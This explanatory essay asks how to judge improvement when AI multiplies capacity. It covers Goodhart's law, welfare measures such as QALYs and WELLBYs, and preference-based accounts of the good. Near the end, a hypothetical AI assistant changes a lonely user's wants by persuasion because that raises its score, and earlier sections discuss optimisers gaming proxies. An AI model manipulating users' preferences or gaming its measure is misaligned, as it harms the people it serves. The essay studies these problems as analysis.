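# What counts as an improvement when AI lets people do far more: the problem of choosing measurable goals

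## What it means to call a change an improvement

A change is an improvement if it leaves things better, by some standard, than they were at some starting point. People mostly judge improvement with numbers, such as test scores for schools or waiting times for hospitals. These numbers stand in for things that are harder to observe, like learning and health, and they are often good enough when people can change only a little at a time. Artificial intelligence (AI) now lets people do much more, much faster, so far more depends on which goal they choose and how closely the number follows what they care about.

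Suppose a school's average score on a reading test rises from 62 to 70 in a year. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on the comparison. If a flood closed the school for two months the year before, and the average before the flood was 71, the school has only nearly recovered. One could also compare the year with what would have happened anyway. If scores at similar schools rose by ten points because the exam board set an easier test, this school lost ground.

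Whether a change is an improvement also depends on the standard used to judge it. Suppose the teachers found time for reading practice by dropping music and most of history. A parent who cares mainly about reading will see a gain, but one who wants a broad education may see a loss.

Whether a change is an improvement also depends on who is better off. A school's average reading score rises by eight points if 75 of its 100 pupils gain twelve points each and the other 25 lose four each. Those 25 had a bad year, and anyone who thinks a school owes most to its weakest readers could reasonably call the year a failure. The average can also rise without any pupil reading better, if the school stops admitting weak readers. People can agree on every fact about the school and still disagree about whether it improved.

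### Goods, measures and targets

The underlying good is what people value, in this case learning, whether or not anyone can measure it. A measure is a quantity, such as the reading score, that people record because they think it indicates the underlying good. The score becomes a proxy once someone pursues it in place of learning, for instance when the head teacher builds the timetable around raising it. A target is a level of the measure that someone commits to reaching, such as an average of 75 by next summer. A school that only records its scores has a measure but no proxy or target, even if it uses the same test as a school that has all three.

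Philosophers also separate final goods, which people want for their own sake, from means, which people want for what they lead to. A pupil wants a good grade to get into college, college to get a job, and the job for the income. The chain has to end in something worth having for its own sake. Some things are both means and final goods. Reading is useful, and many people would want to be able to read even if it brought them nothing else. A pure means is worth having only while it leads to something else worth having, so a measure of a means can keep rising after the means has stopped doing any good.

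Education shows how hard it can be to say what the goal is. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, David Manheim (2020) lists life satisfaction, fitness for the future job market, intellectual curiosity and informed citizenship among the outcomes people want from it. These take decades to show and often conflict. He notes that grades correlate poorly with them, and argues that when goals conflict there may be no single measure that lines up with all of them. A better test would give a school more information about its pupils' reading, but it wouldn't settle whether the school exists to prepare them for work or to make them curious.

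### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The best-known warning about measures comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the growth of the money supply, relying on relationships that had held in past data, but those relationships broke down. Commenting on this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

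In a later recollection, which a central-banking blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart explained that the oil shock and high inflation would have weakened such relationships anyway. But he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to involve exactly the quantities that central banks had chosen as targets. He repeated a line attributed to Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Goodhart meant his "law" as a joke.

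The version of Goodhart's law most people quote today comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about examinations, as *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's open research glossary, points out. But her sentence applies to any measure, which makes it much broader than Goodhart's original point about the statistical relationships a government relies on to steer an economy.

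Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion independently and probably earlier. Versions of his law go back to 1969, and the usual wording dates from 1976 and appeared in a journal in 1979. According to the law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell applied this to schools. He thought achievement tests may be good indicators of learning when teachers teach normally for general competence, but that once the scores become the goal, they stop indicating much and the teaching suffers.

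That last part makes Campbell's claim stronger than Goodhart's, because it means the pupils get a worse education in addition to the government losing a reliable instrument. Both men described tendencies, and neither said how much pressure causes the damage or how bad it gets.

### Four ways a measure comes apart from the goal

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) tried to make the idea more exact. In their model, a "regulator" (whoever is trying to steer a system) has a true goal G but cannot observe it well enough to act on it. The regulator uses a measure M instead, and accepts only states of the world in which M reaches some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this use of M breaks the statistical relationship between M and G. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

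The first is *regressional*. Any score is partly noise, so choosing the highest scores also favors luck. A district that gives a prize to the school with this year's best results will probably pick a good school that also had a lucky year, and that school's results will probably be lower next year. In the simplest model, M = G + noise. If learning and luck both follow a bell curve and vary equally from school to school, a school that scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points above it in learning. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is fairly mild, though, because in this model the school with the higher score is still probably the better one.

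*Extremal* effects arise when pursuing a high score leads to conditions unlike those in which people found the measure to work. Suppose ordinary schools set between half an hour and two hours of homework a night, and within that range pupils with more homework learn more. An inspector who ranks schools by homework might give top marks to one that sets six hours, where the pupils are too tired to learn anything. The straight line relating homework to learning in ordinary schools was only an approximation, and nobody had data from a school like this one.

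In the *causal* case, the regulator's own action changes the connection between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores may rise on two different tests, but the two sets of scores become less closely related, and further training of this kind may achieve less and less. In the crudest version, the teacher alters the marks, which raises M without changing G.

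Finally, the effect is *adversarial* when other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. Suppose an education ministry pays teachers by results and a teacher alters the marks to earn the bonus. The act is the same as before, but now the ministry is the regulator and the teacher is working against it. Choosing statistics more carefully would not help the ministry much, because the teacher can study the new ones too.

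### Why greater capacity to act raises the stakes

A person's capacity to act is the range of outcomes they can bring about with the means available. A head teacher with a small budget can choose among a handful of timetables, all close to last year's. People have seen plenty of schools like that and know roughly what a few extra points on the test are worth there. If the same head could give every child unlimited private tuition and a curriculum that changed overnight in response to the day's answers, many more kinds of school would become possible. The one with the highest scores might resemble no school that anyone has examined, so nobody would have tested whether scores are a good measure there. The tuition might produce superb readers or children who are superb only at one test, and the scores alone would look the same.

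Greater capacity also usually means more options to search through, and therefore more optimisation pressure, which is how strongly someone searches and selects for a high score. In the regressional model, if learning and luck each have a standard deviation of one unit, the best-scoring of ten options will score about 2.2 units above average, and about 1.1 of those units will be learning. The best of ten thousand will score about 5.4 units above average, with about 2.7 of learning. The gap between score and learning more than doubles, but so does the learning, so the harder search still gives a better result in this model. More pressure can make things worse than they were at the start only if one of the other mechanisms is at work, and working out exactly when that happens takes a more detailed model.

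Manheim and Garrabrant argue that how much Goodhart effects matter depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, so the extra power that AI offers makes the problem especially critical. One can object that extra capacity also makes better measurement possible. A school that could hold an hour's conversation with every pupil each week would hardly need the reading test. The strength of this objection depends on whether people get better at judging results as fast as they get better at producing them.

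METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how much a model can do by its "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled human, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, made by the AI company Anthropic, to its chart of time horizons. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published the following month, gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, or two working days.

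METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a notice, added on the same day, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. These tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear criteria for success that a computer can check. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, who would be slower than someone already familiar with the project. METR has also found that AI systems perform substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole rather than scored automatically. So the best evidence of the new capacity comes from work that already has a good measure, and it is weaker evidence about work where people still argue over what counts as success.

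The second event is a single project, described in Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 8, 2026). Sumner used a pre-release Anthropic model to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The work took 11 days in May, with about 64 copies of the model running at once at the peak, and would have cost around $165,000 at the public price. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. He says they would never have done it. The realistic alternative was to leave the program in Zig and keep fixing the same kinds of bugs one by one.

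Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the one-year figure is his own estimate, though not an outlandish one. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite that engineers expect to take nine months typically takes about 18 with luck, and can take more than two years, because the old version keeps gaining features. Willison (2026), a programmer, looked for traces of the new code in July and concluded that it appeared to be running in production on millions of devices.

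Sumner could trust a million lines of new code, far more than he could read closely, largely because Bun already had a test suite that made over a million checks. He used the tests as his measure of success, merging the new version only when every test passed on every platform. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from an instruction that looked the same in both languages, but Rust left it out of the release version, so the debugging version worked and the released one could fail. Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 older bugs, so by most standards the change was an improvement. But his measure was unusually thorough, and there was little dispute about what Bun was supposed to do.

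Most goals come with neither, and people disagree about what to do then. One view is that we need a better measure. Another is that improvement means getting what people want, and a third is that it means giving them more real freedom to live in ways they have reason to value. The fourth is that no fixed measure can replace judgement, and that part of the danger in relying on one is what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, where people adopt a simplified measure as their own value. People who hold these four views often agree about small changes. They disagree about what counts as better once far more is possible, when pursuing a measure does harm, and whether people can avoid that harm by pursuing the measure less hard or by changing it as they go.

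## The view that the answer is a better measure

People who hold this view can accept everything Goodhart and Campbell said. They conclude that we should choose measures more carefully and keep improving them, because people who decide without a stated measure still rank the options, but in a way that nobody else can see.

Suppose a county council has £600,000 to spend on either a clinic for people with long-term joint pain or a charity that would arrange weekly visits and outings for lonely people. Five councillors could read the proposals and vote. But they might have voted differently on another afternoon, or if the charity had sent a better speaker, and a disappointed patient would learn from the minutes only that the vote was three to two. If the council had announced that it would fund whichever programme produced more health per pound, the patient could check the sums and could object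 if the council used a different rule next year.

The council also needs some way to weigh pain relief against company. Sara MacLennan and Iven Stead, two government economists, call this comparing apples and oranges in HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021). British officials usually make such comparisons by converting costs and benefits into pounds. This works only if they convert the same benefit at the same rate each time.

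Goods that nobody measures can also be neglected. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education count for nothing. He thinks even a crude measure, such as hours spent in art classes, would ease the pressure to drop the subject altogether. The same problem arises in budgets. MacLennan and Stead list loneliness, trust and community relations among the things that clearly affect well-being but often have no monetary value in official analysis. David Frayman, who researches this at the London School of Economics, says government analysis includes only some of the non-monetary effects of policies. If the council's accountants have no figure for the value of companionship, the charity's £600,000 proposal will seem to achieve very little.

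### Three measures and what they leave out

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a given period. To avoid counting anything twice, statisticians count only the value each producer adds. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for £100, the miller sells the flour to a baker for £180, and the baker sells the bread for £300, GDP rises by £300 (£100 + £80 + £120). Statisticians mostly value free public services at what they cost to provide, and they remove the effect of inflation when they compare years.

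GDP counts a paid nanny's work but not that of a parent who looks after a child at home. In the Daily Tribune's *Bring the GDP Dashboard’s indicators to life* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres writes that GDP is the same whether income goes to a billionaire or to someone who is hungry, and that deforestation and overfishing count towards it. In the United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), an expert group led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig defends GDP as a measure of economic activity and credits growth with helping to pay for schools and health systems. But the group notes that in Northern America, healthy life expectancy stalled in the early 2010s and began to fall even before the pandemic, despite strong growth.

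The group calls it myopic to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone, since AI could bring much faster productivity growth and mass unemployment at the same time. GDP can also miss gains. If a free AI tutor replaces a paid one, spending on tutoring falls even if pupils learn just as much.

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) measures health. Researchers describe a person's health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. They then give each state a weight, where 1 means no problems on any dimension and 0 means as bad as being dead. One way to find the weight is to ask people how many years of full health they would accept in exchange for ten years in that state. If the answer is eight, the weight is 0.8. Researchers multiply the change in weight by the number of years it lasts, so moving one person from 0.6 to 0.8 for five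 years produces one QALY. British government guidance values a QALY at £60,000 in 2014 prices, or about £70,000 in 2019 prices.

A QALY leaves out anything those five dimensions don't cover. Someone who moves easily and feels no pain but hasn't spoken to a friend in a month might score close to full health.

The life-satisfaction year, or WELLBY, is based on a survey question asking people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* defines one WELLBY as a one-point change for one person for one year. Analysts estimate how much a programme changes people's answers, and for how long, then add up the changes. What Works Centre for Wellbeing (2020) describes this adding up as the classical utilitarian approach, in which every person and every point on the scale count equally. Moving someone from 2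 to 3 is therefore worth as much as moving someone from 8 to 9. Anyone who thinks the more miserable person has a stronger claim has to argue for that separately.

Life satisfaction covers much more than health, but how people rate it depends on what they are used to and whom they compare themselves with. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, people tend to adapt to a promotion or a divorce, but unemployed people stay less satisfied for as long as they are out of work. A rise in someone else's income can lower a person's satisfaction. The large British survey that asks about well-being also doesn't reach people in care homes or prisons.

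MacLennan and Stead wanted a price for a WELLBY that agreed with the price of a QALY, £70,000. People with no health problems report a life satisfaction of about 8. They also needed the score at which a person is indifferent between living and dying, and on thin evidence they chose 1. One QALY then covers the seven points from 1 to 8, so a WELLBY is worth about £10,000. A small British study had put the indifference score nearer 2, which would make a WELLBY worth about £11,700. They took their upper figure of £16,000 from an experiment in which 282 people chose between different combinations of income and life satisfaction. They recommended the midpoint, £13,000.

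### Two programmes change places

Suppose the pain clinic would treat 200 people, raising their health weight by 0.15 and their life satisfaction by 0.5 points for two years. The charity would reach 500 people, raising their health weight by 0.02 but their life satisfaction by 0.4 points, also for two years. Each programme would cost the full £600,000.

| Programme | QALYs | Cost per QALY | WELLBYs | Cost per WELLBY |
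|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain clinic | 60 | £10,000 | 200 | £3,000 |
| Visits and outings | 20 | £30,000 | 400 | £1,500 |

For the same money, the clinic produces three times as much health as the charity but half as much life satisfaction, so the better choice depends on which the council wants. The numbers are invented, but the direction is realistic. Frijters and Krekel (2022) propose ranking policies by WELLBYs per unit of public money, and say that social life and the environment count for far more on this measure than in traditional cost-benefit analysis.

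The council can't avoid the choice by converting everything into pounds, because the result depends on how it does the conversion. At about £70,000 each, the clinic's 60 QALYs are worth £4.2 million. The charity's 400 WELLBYs are worth £5.2 million at the recommended value, which puts the charity ahead, but £4 million at the lower value of £10,000 each, which puts the clinic ahead. If the council values the clinic through its patients' life satisfaction, the clinic's benefit is worth only £2.6 million. The conversion assumes that a QALY is always worth seven WELLBYs, but these patients gained just over three for each QALY.

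They may have gained so little because they had grown used to the pain and were fairly satisfied before the clinic opened. A larger survey wouldn't settle whether the pain had come to matter less to them or still mattered as much as ever but no longer showed up on the scale.

### Dashboards, indices and weights

If every measure leaves something out, an obvious remedy is to use several and show them side by side in a dashboard, without adding them up. The United Nations group proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, including life satisfaction, loneliness, homicides, air pollution and the share of wealth that the richest 1% own. A government could use it to see where things are getting worse. But the group accepts that when some indicators improve and others worsen, a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall.

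A composite index gives an overall answer. To build one, statisticians put each indicator on a common scale, decide how much each counts, and combine them. The table shows scores out of 100 for three imaginary towns. In the last two columns, one indicator counts for half and the other two for a quarter each.

| Town | Income | Health | Air quality | Equal weights | Income counts half | Air quality counts half |
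|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 67.5 | 55 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 90 | 63.3 | 57.5 | 70 |

Each town comes first under one set of weights. Town A is first when income counts for half the score and last under the other two sets of weights, though nothing about the town has changed. The weights would matter much less if one town had the best score on everything.

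The choice of common scale also affects the ranking. If statisticians set 0 and 100 at the dirtiest and cleanest air in the country instead of the world, the same difference in pollution becomes a bigger difference in score. Air quality then has more influence on the ranking, even with equal weights.

The Human Development Index, which the UN has published since 1990, gives equal weight to its dimensions. The group calls this transparent but "essentially arbitrary", because nobody has shown that one unit of health on the index is worth one unit of education. Statisticians can instead derive weights from patterns in the data, but those patterns don't show what matters, so the statisticians still make a value judgement without stating it. Experts or the public can deliberate about the weights, though the result depends on how organisers frame the question and whom they invite. Researchers can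 also estimate how much of one dimension people would trade for another, but this is hard to do well.

### Official work in 2026

The Secretary-General appointed the expert group in May 2025, after member states asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, dates the final report to May 4, 2026. Many countries already collect the data for close to half of the 31 indicators, because these come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets UN members adopted for 2030. The group wants governments to start their own versions of the set by 2027 and the UN to report on every country each year from then on.

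Its members couldn't agree on a headline number. They describe two candidates. One is household income per person, which statisticians would adjust upwards in countries with less inequality than a fixed reference level and downwards in those with more. The other would also reduce the figure when something such as health or the environment falls short of a benchmark.

Governments are also divided on this. Spain, which was helping to lead the talks, asked for contributions in July and received more than 160. The resulting September paper records that some want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single index (United Nations, 2026). The talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has mapped 21 of the 31 indicators, and Britain tracks 59 of its own.

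The expert group also drew on the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, whose Better Life Initiative had already developed indicators for many dimensions of well-being. The WELLBY has played a larger part in actual decisions. By 2022, according to Frijters and Krekel, Britain and New Zealand had both included it in their guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

Slow data is a practical weakness of all this work. GDP figures come out every quarter, but several of the dashboard's indicators arrive two to four years late. A government trying to find out in 2026 how AI is affecting its citizens' lives might be looking at data from 2023. The group expects AI to affect every part of its framework and perhaps to change how people define progress, which is one reason it wants experts to keep revising the indicators.

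### Making a measure harder to game

Suppose the council chooses life satisfaction and pays the charity for every point its clients gain. The charity could sign people up just after a bereavement, because many of them would recover somewhat without its help. Or its visitors could remind clients, shortly before the survey, how much the charity had done for them. Manheim discusses several ways to make this kind of gaming harder, all of which have drawbacks.

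The council could keep its questions secret, as exam boards do. This works only if the charity understands the goal well enough to pursue it without knowing the questions. Clients will talk about what the survey asked, so the council would need new questions each year. It would also have to trust its own officials, who may be tempted to leak the questions if their careers depend on the results.

It could also measure more things, such as how often clients see friends and whether they still do so a year after the visits end. Gaming five measures is usually harder than gaming one, especially if the measures call for different behaviour. But someone has to collect the data for each measure and work out how the charity might cheat on it. More measures also don't help if the same trick works on all of them, such as a visitor coaching clients on how to answer the questions.

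If the council uses several measures, it could draw lots to decide how much each will count. The charity then has less to gain from concentrating on the easiest measure. But weights chosen by chance won't match what the council cares about, and a charity that did excellent work might lose money on an unlucky draw. Manheim notes that people may see this as unfair and put in less effort.

Finally, the council could wait until the year is over and then choose the measure. If the life-satisfaction figures look suspicious, it can ignore them. But officials could also pick whichever figure makes a charity they like look good, and the charity gets no guidance during the year. Manheim proposes that the council publish a list of measures in advance and afterwards only drop some or change their weights, preferably with an outsider making the choice.

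One argument for measuring was that a patient could check the council's sums against a rule it had announced. Keeping measures secret or choosing them late conflicts with that. Manheim thinks public authorities have a heavier duty than private firms to be fair and hard to corrupt, so the conflict is worst for them. They can reduce it by publishing the questions after the survey or by announcing beforehand exactly how they will draw the lots. Either way, the charity still won't know during the year what will count.

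### Deciding what to measure

None of these precautions would settle whether the council should count health or life satisfaction. Critics of this view say that every measure already contains a judgment about what is good. Someone who uses QALYs has decided that health is what counts, and someone who adds up WELLBYs has decided that only the total matters, however unequally people share it. Even the price of a WELLBY depends partly on the value an earlier government put on a year of health. The critics conclude that asking for a better measure makes sense only after people have agreed on what to measure. Manheim largely accepts this. His process starts with agreeing on a coherent goal, and he says a measure built on incompatible goals is often worse than doing nothing.

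Defenders reply that the councillors can't avoid the question by refusing to measure. If they vote for the clinic, they have put these patients' pain above other people's loneliness, and nobody can tell by how much or whether they would do it again. A declared standard lets critics see where the judgement lies. A reader of MacLennan and Stead's paper can see that they set the bottom of the scale at 1, and can then argue for 2 instead and work out what difference it makes. People can also revise a declared standard, as Britain did after the pandemic when it changed its well-being indicators to give more attention to inequality, including unpaid care.

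This seems right about criticism, but people can criticise a measure for a long time without replacing it. The economist Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that one can infer very little about a nation's welfare from such a figure. More than ninety years later, the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026) calls GDP the number governments watch most closely. The UN group thinks this is partly because a single familiar figure is appealing and partly because laws and financial rules use it. Any successor to GDP would probably become hard to replace for the same reasons. And if Nguyen is right about value capture, some people will no longer want to revise it.

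Critics of a measure also need some grounds other than the measure itself. A patient who says that life satisfaction gives too little weight to her pain can't show it by pointing to her score. She might say instead that she wanted the clinic and that the council should have asked her.

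## The view that improvement is getting what people want

On this view, a change is an improvement if it gives people more of what they want. The patient who wanted the clinic doesn't have to show that it would produce more health or life satisfaction than the charity, because her wanting it already counts in its favour.

If the council dropped both programmes and divided its £600,000 equally among the 200 patients and the 500 lonely people, each would get about £857. One patient might pay for physiotherapy, while another might prefer to live with the pain and mend her roof. A lonely man might buy train tickets to visit his sister. The council wouldn't need to know about the roof or the sister, or decide whether pain matters more than loneliness. Nobody could buy a place at the clinic, which costs £3,000, with £857. But people usually know their own lives better than an official does, and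 they have to live with the result.

The view also allows for different kinds of good life, so a monk and a racing driver can both do well. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces such accounts to the intuition that the ends we use to judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. A hermit who likes being a hermit could reasonably object if the council told him his life was going badly because he scored low on social contact.

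Economists have long assumed that people act to satisfy their preferences, and they use people's choices as evidence of what they want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against using preferences as the standard for AI, but even they call the economists' assumption "wildly successful".

### Actual wants, informed wants and full reflection

People sometimes choose things only because they have their facts wrong. In an example from the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. If a friend who knows this hands him box A, Fred gets the box he chose but not the diamond he wants.

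Fred actually prefers box A. His informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the facts and reasoned without mistakes, is for box B. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that anyone who relies on informed preferences must correct the wants they observe, so they are no longer simply reporting what people want. Informed preferences can also be harmful, since someone who knows all the facts may still want to hurt himself or his neighbour.

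The American philosopher Peter Railton added a step in the 1980s. He argued that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. Norlin (1995), reviewing a critic of such accounts, calls this informed self the "Ideal Advisor". The step matters because the informed self and the actual self need different things. A patient who knew everything about her illness would not need a second opinion, but she would want her actual self to get one.

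In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) extended the idea to humanity as a whole and proposed it as the objective for a "Friendly" AI. Such an AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, could think more quickly, were closer to the people they hope to be, and had matured further together. It would act on those wishes where they agree.

Each step removes more mistakes but makes the answer harder to check. The council can ask a patient what she wants today, but nobody can ask her what she would want if she had grown up further together with the rest of humanity.

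### When people have learned to want less

Joint pain has kept Joan, a hypothetical patient, at home for six years, and she has stopped wanting to go out. When the council asks what she would like, she asks for a bigger television. If satisfying wants is all that matters, the television is a perfectly good result, and it's much cheaper than treatment. A council that wanted to satisfy as many wants as possible per pound would even have a reason to keep people's hopes low.

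People may stop wanting what they can't get. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book on this subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen applied the point to poverty. In a passage Gabriel quotes, Sen writes that someone who has had a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than people who grew up with more. Gabriel worries that an AI system acting on such preferences would rely on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

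Defenders can reply that Joan's preference isn't informed. The council could tell her what the clinic does, introduce her to former patients and offer her a month's trial. If she then asked for the treatment, the council would have reached the right answer by following her informed wants. Adapting also isn't always a mistake. A runner who takes up chess after an injury and comes to love it hasn't fooled himself. Overruling him because his new wants look stunted is the kind of interference this view is meant to prevent.

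This reply works when a person has adapted by coming to believe something false, but less well when the want itself has changed. Joan might understand everything about the clinic and still not care about going out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences that adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment are no more rational or informed than the earlier ones. To give Joan's new want less weight, we need some standard besides what she wants, such as how much she is really free to do.

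### Whether there could be an ideal adviser

Two papers from the mid-1990s question whether the fully informed adviser makes sense. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind it as a "birds-eye point of view" that would include the viewpoints of all the people one might have become.

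Suppose Joan has lived in one village for forty years and could either stay or move to a city. To advise her, her ideal self would need to know what each life is like to live, which takes more than facts about rents and bus routes. But Joan may be content in the village partly because she has never known anything else. Her ideal self couldn't feel that contentment as Joan does while vividly remembering the city, yet would need to remember the city to compare the two lives.

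Joan's judgement would also change with experience, so she might rank whichever life she had lived most recently first. Sobel objects that this leaves too many viewpoints, with no obvious way to choose between them. Imagining a version of Joan without the limits that make her see things from one side raises another problem, because Sobel, as quoted in Murphy (1999), thinks those limits play a fundamental part in shaping how we value things at all.

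Murphy also discusses Rosati's doubt about whether such an adviser would have any authority over the actual person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid. If more knowledge and time would turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist, he might wonder why that person's wishes should count as his own. Loeb (1995) examined Railton's account and a similar one by Richard Brandt, and concluded that philosophers should abandon the approach.

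One reply is that an adviser can be useful without being perfect. People learn a lot from a friend who has tried two careers, even though she hasn't tried all of them. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* makes the related point that ideal-adviser theories are usually attempts to say what is good, while Yudkowsky was looking for a way to approximate it.

That helps Yudkowsky more than Railton, since a method can be useful even if nobody could carry it out perfectly. But if there is no ideal adviser to approximate, and two equally careful attempts to extrapolate Joan's wishes recommend different lives, her informed wants don't settle which life is better for her. Correcting Fred's mistake about the boxes is still easy. Choosing between very different lives is harder, and people face more of those choices as they become able to do more.

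### One record of choices, opposite wants

Even ordinary wants are hard to identify from behaviour. Suppose that every evening for a year, Arthur, one of the charity's clients, can go on an outing or stay at home, and he always stays at home. His behaviour has at least three possible explanations.

| What Arthur wants | Value of staying home | Value of going out | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
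| Quiet | 1 | 0 | Takes the option he values more | Stays home |
| Company | 0 | 1 | Takes the option he values less | Stays home |
| Neither in particular | 0 | 0 | Stays home out of habit | Stays home |

If he wants quiet, the charity should leave him alone, but if he wants company, it should keep knocking. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They represent a person's wants as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and the way the person turns wants into actions as a "planner" p. The person's behaviour is then p(R). Now take another planner, −p, which responds to any set of wants exactly as p would respond to the opposite set, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If someone with this planner also has the opposite wants, −R, the two reversals cancel out:

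(−p)(−R) = p(R)

So a person with the opposite wants and the opposite way of choosing behaves identically. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking wouldn't help either, because saying "I like a quiet evening" is also behaviour, and if Arthur says it, someone who always acts against his wants might say it too.

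Preferring the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the explanation that Arthur wants the opposite is about as simple. The explanation that he wants nothing and just stays at home is among the simplest. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include their particular biases. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

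Nobody who knew Arthur would think he picks the worse option every night. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. They conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and that a machine would need some of these too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An observer who assumes this can treat a rushed decision as weaker evidence of what someone wants than a considered one, and can set aside the idea that Arthur is trying to defeat himself. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to put into practice.

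People can still often tell what someone wants, but only by relying on a judgement about how sensible people behave. A charity worker who decides that Arthur is shy rather than solitary has made such a judgement, and Arthur's record of choices can't confirm it.

### An agent that can change what people want

A capable enough agent can also satisfy people by changing what they want, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that their wants are already there to be discovered. Suppose an AI assistant has two evenings to help Ruth, who is lonely. It can arrange an outing with friends, leave her to a quiet evening, or spend an evening persuading her that she is happier alone. If it persuades her, her wants change from the next evening on.

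| Whose wants | An outing | A quiet evening | An evening of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth now | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Ruth after persuasion | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Two outings are worth 12 by Ruth's present wants, while persuasion followed by a quiet evening is worth 2. But after being persuaded, she would rate the second plan at 20. If the assistant judges each plan by the wants Ruth would have at the end of it, persuasion scores 20 against 12 for the outings. The assistant will then choose persuasion, and Ruth will agree that it did the right thing.

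It could instead score each evening by the wants she has that evening. Two outings then beat persuasion 12 to 10. But over three evenings, persuasion wins 20 to 18, because the assistant has longer to benefit from the change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight rules for deciding which wants should count. The table applies them to Ruth's two evenings.

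| Which wants count | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | Arranges outings | Can hold her to old wants after she has good reason to change |
| Those she has at each moment | Arranges outings, but persuades her if it has three evenings | Rewards changing her wants if this pays off in time |
| Those she has at the end | Persuades her | Ignores what she wanted before |
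| Those she would have had without the assistant | Arranges outings | Gives up on helping her to better wants |
| Those she has at each moment, with a ban on altering how they develop | Arranges outings | May leave the assistant almost nothing it can do |
| Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | Arranges outings | Limits what it can do, and some manipulation pays off at once |
| One set that somebody declares correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
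| Every set she could come to have, with no plan worse than inaction by any of them | Nothing | Often forbids any help |

The last rule is the most cautious, and Carroll and colleagues propose it themselves. It stops the assistant from persuading Ruth because, judged by what she wants now, that plan is worse than two quiet evenings. But it also stops the assistant from arranging outings, because she would object to them if she had learned to like being alone. The rule therefore leaves her lonely because of wishes she may never have.

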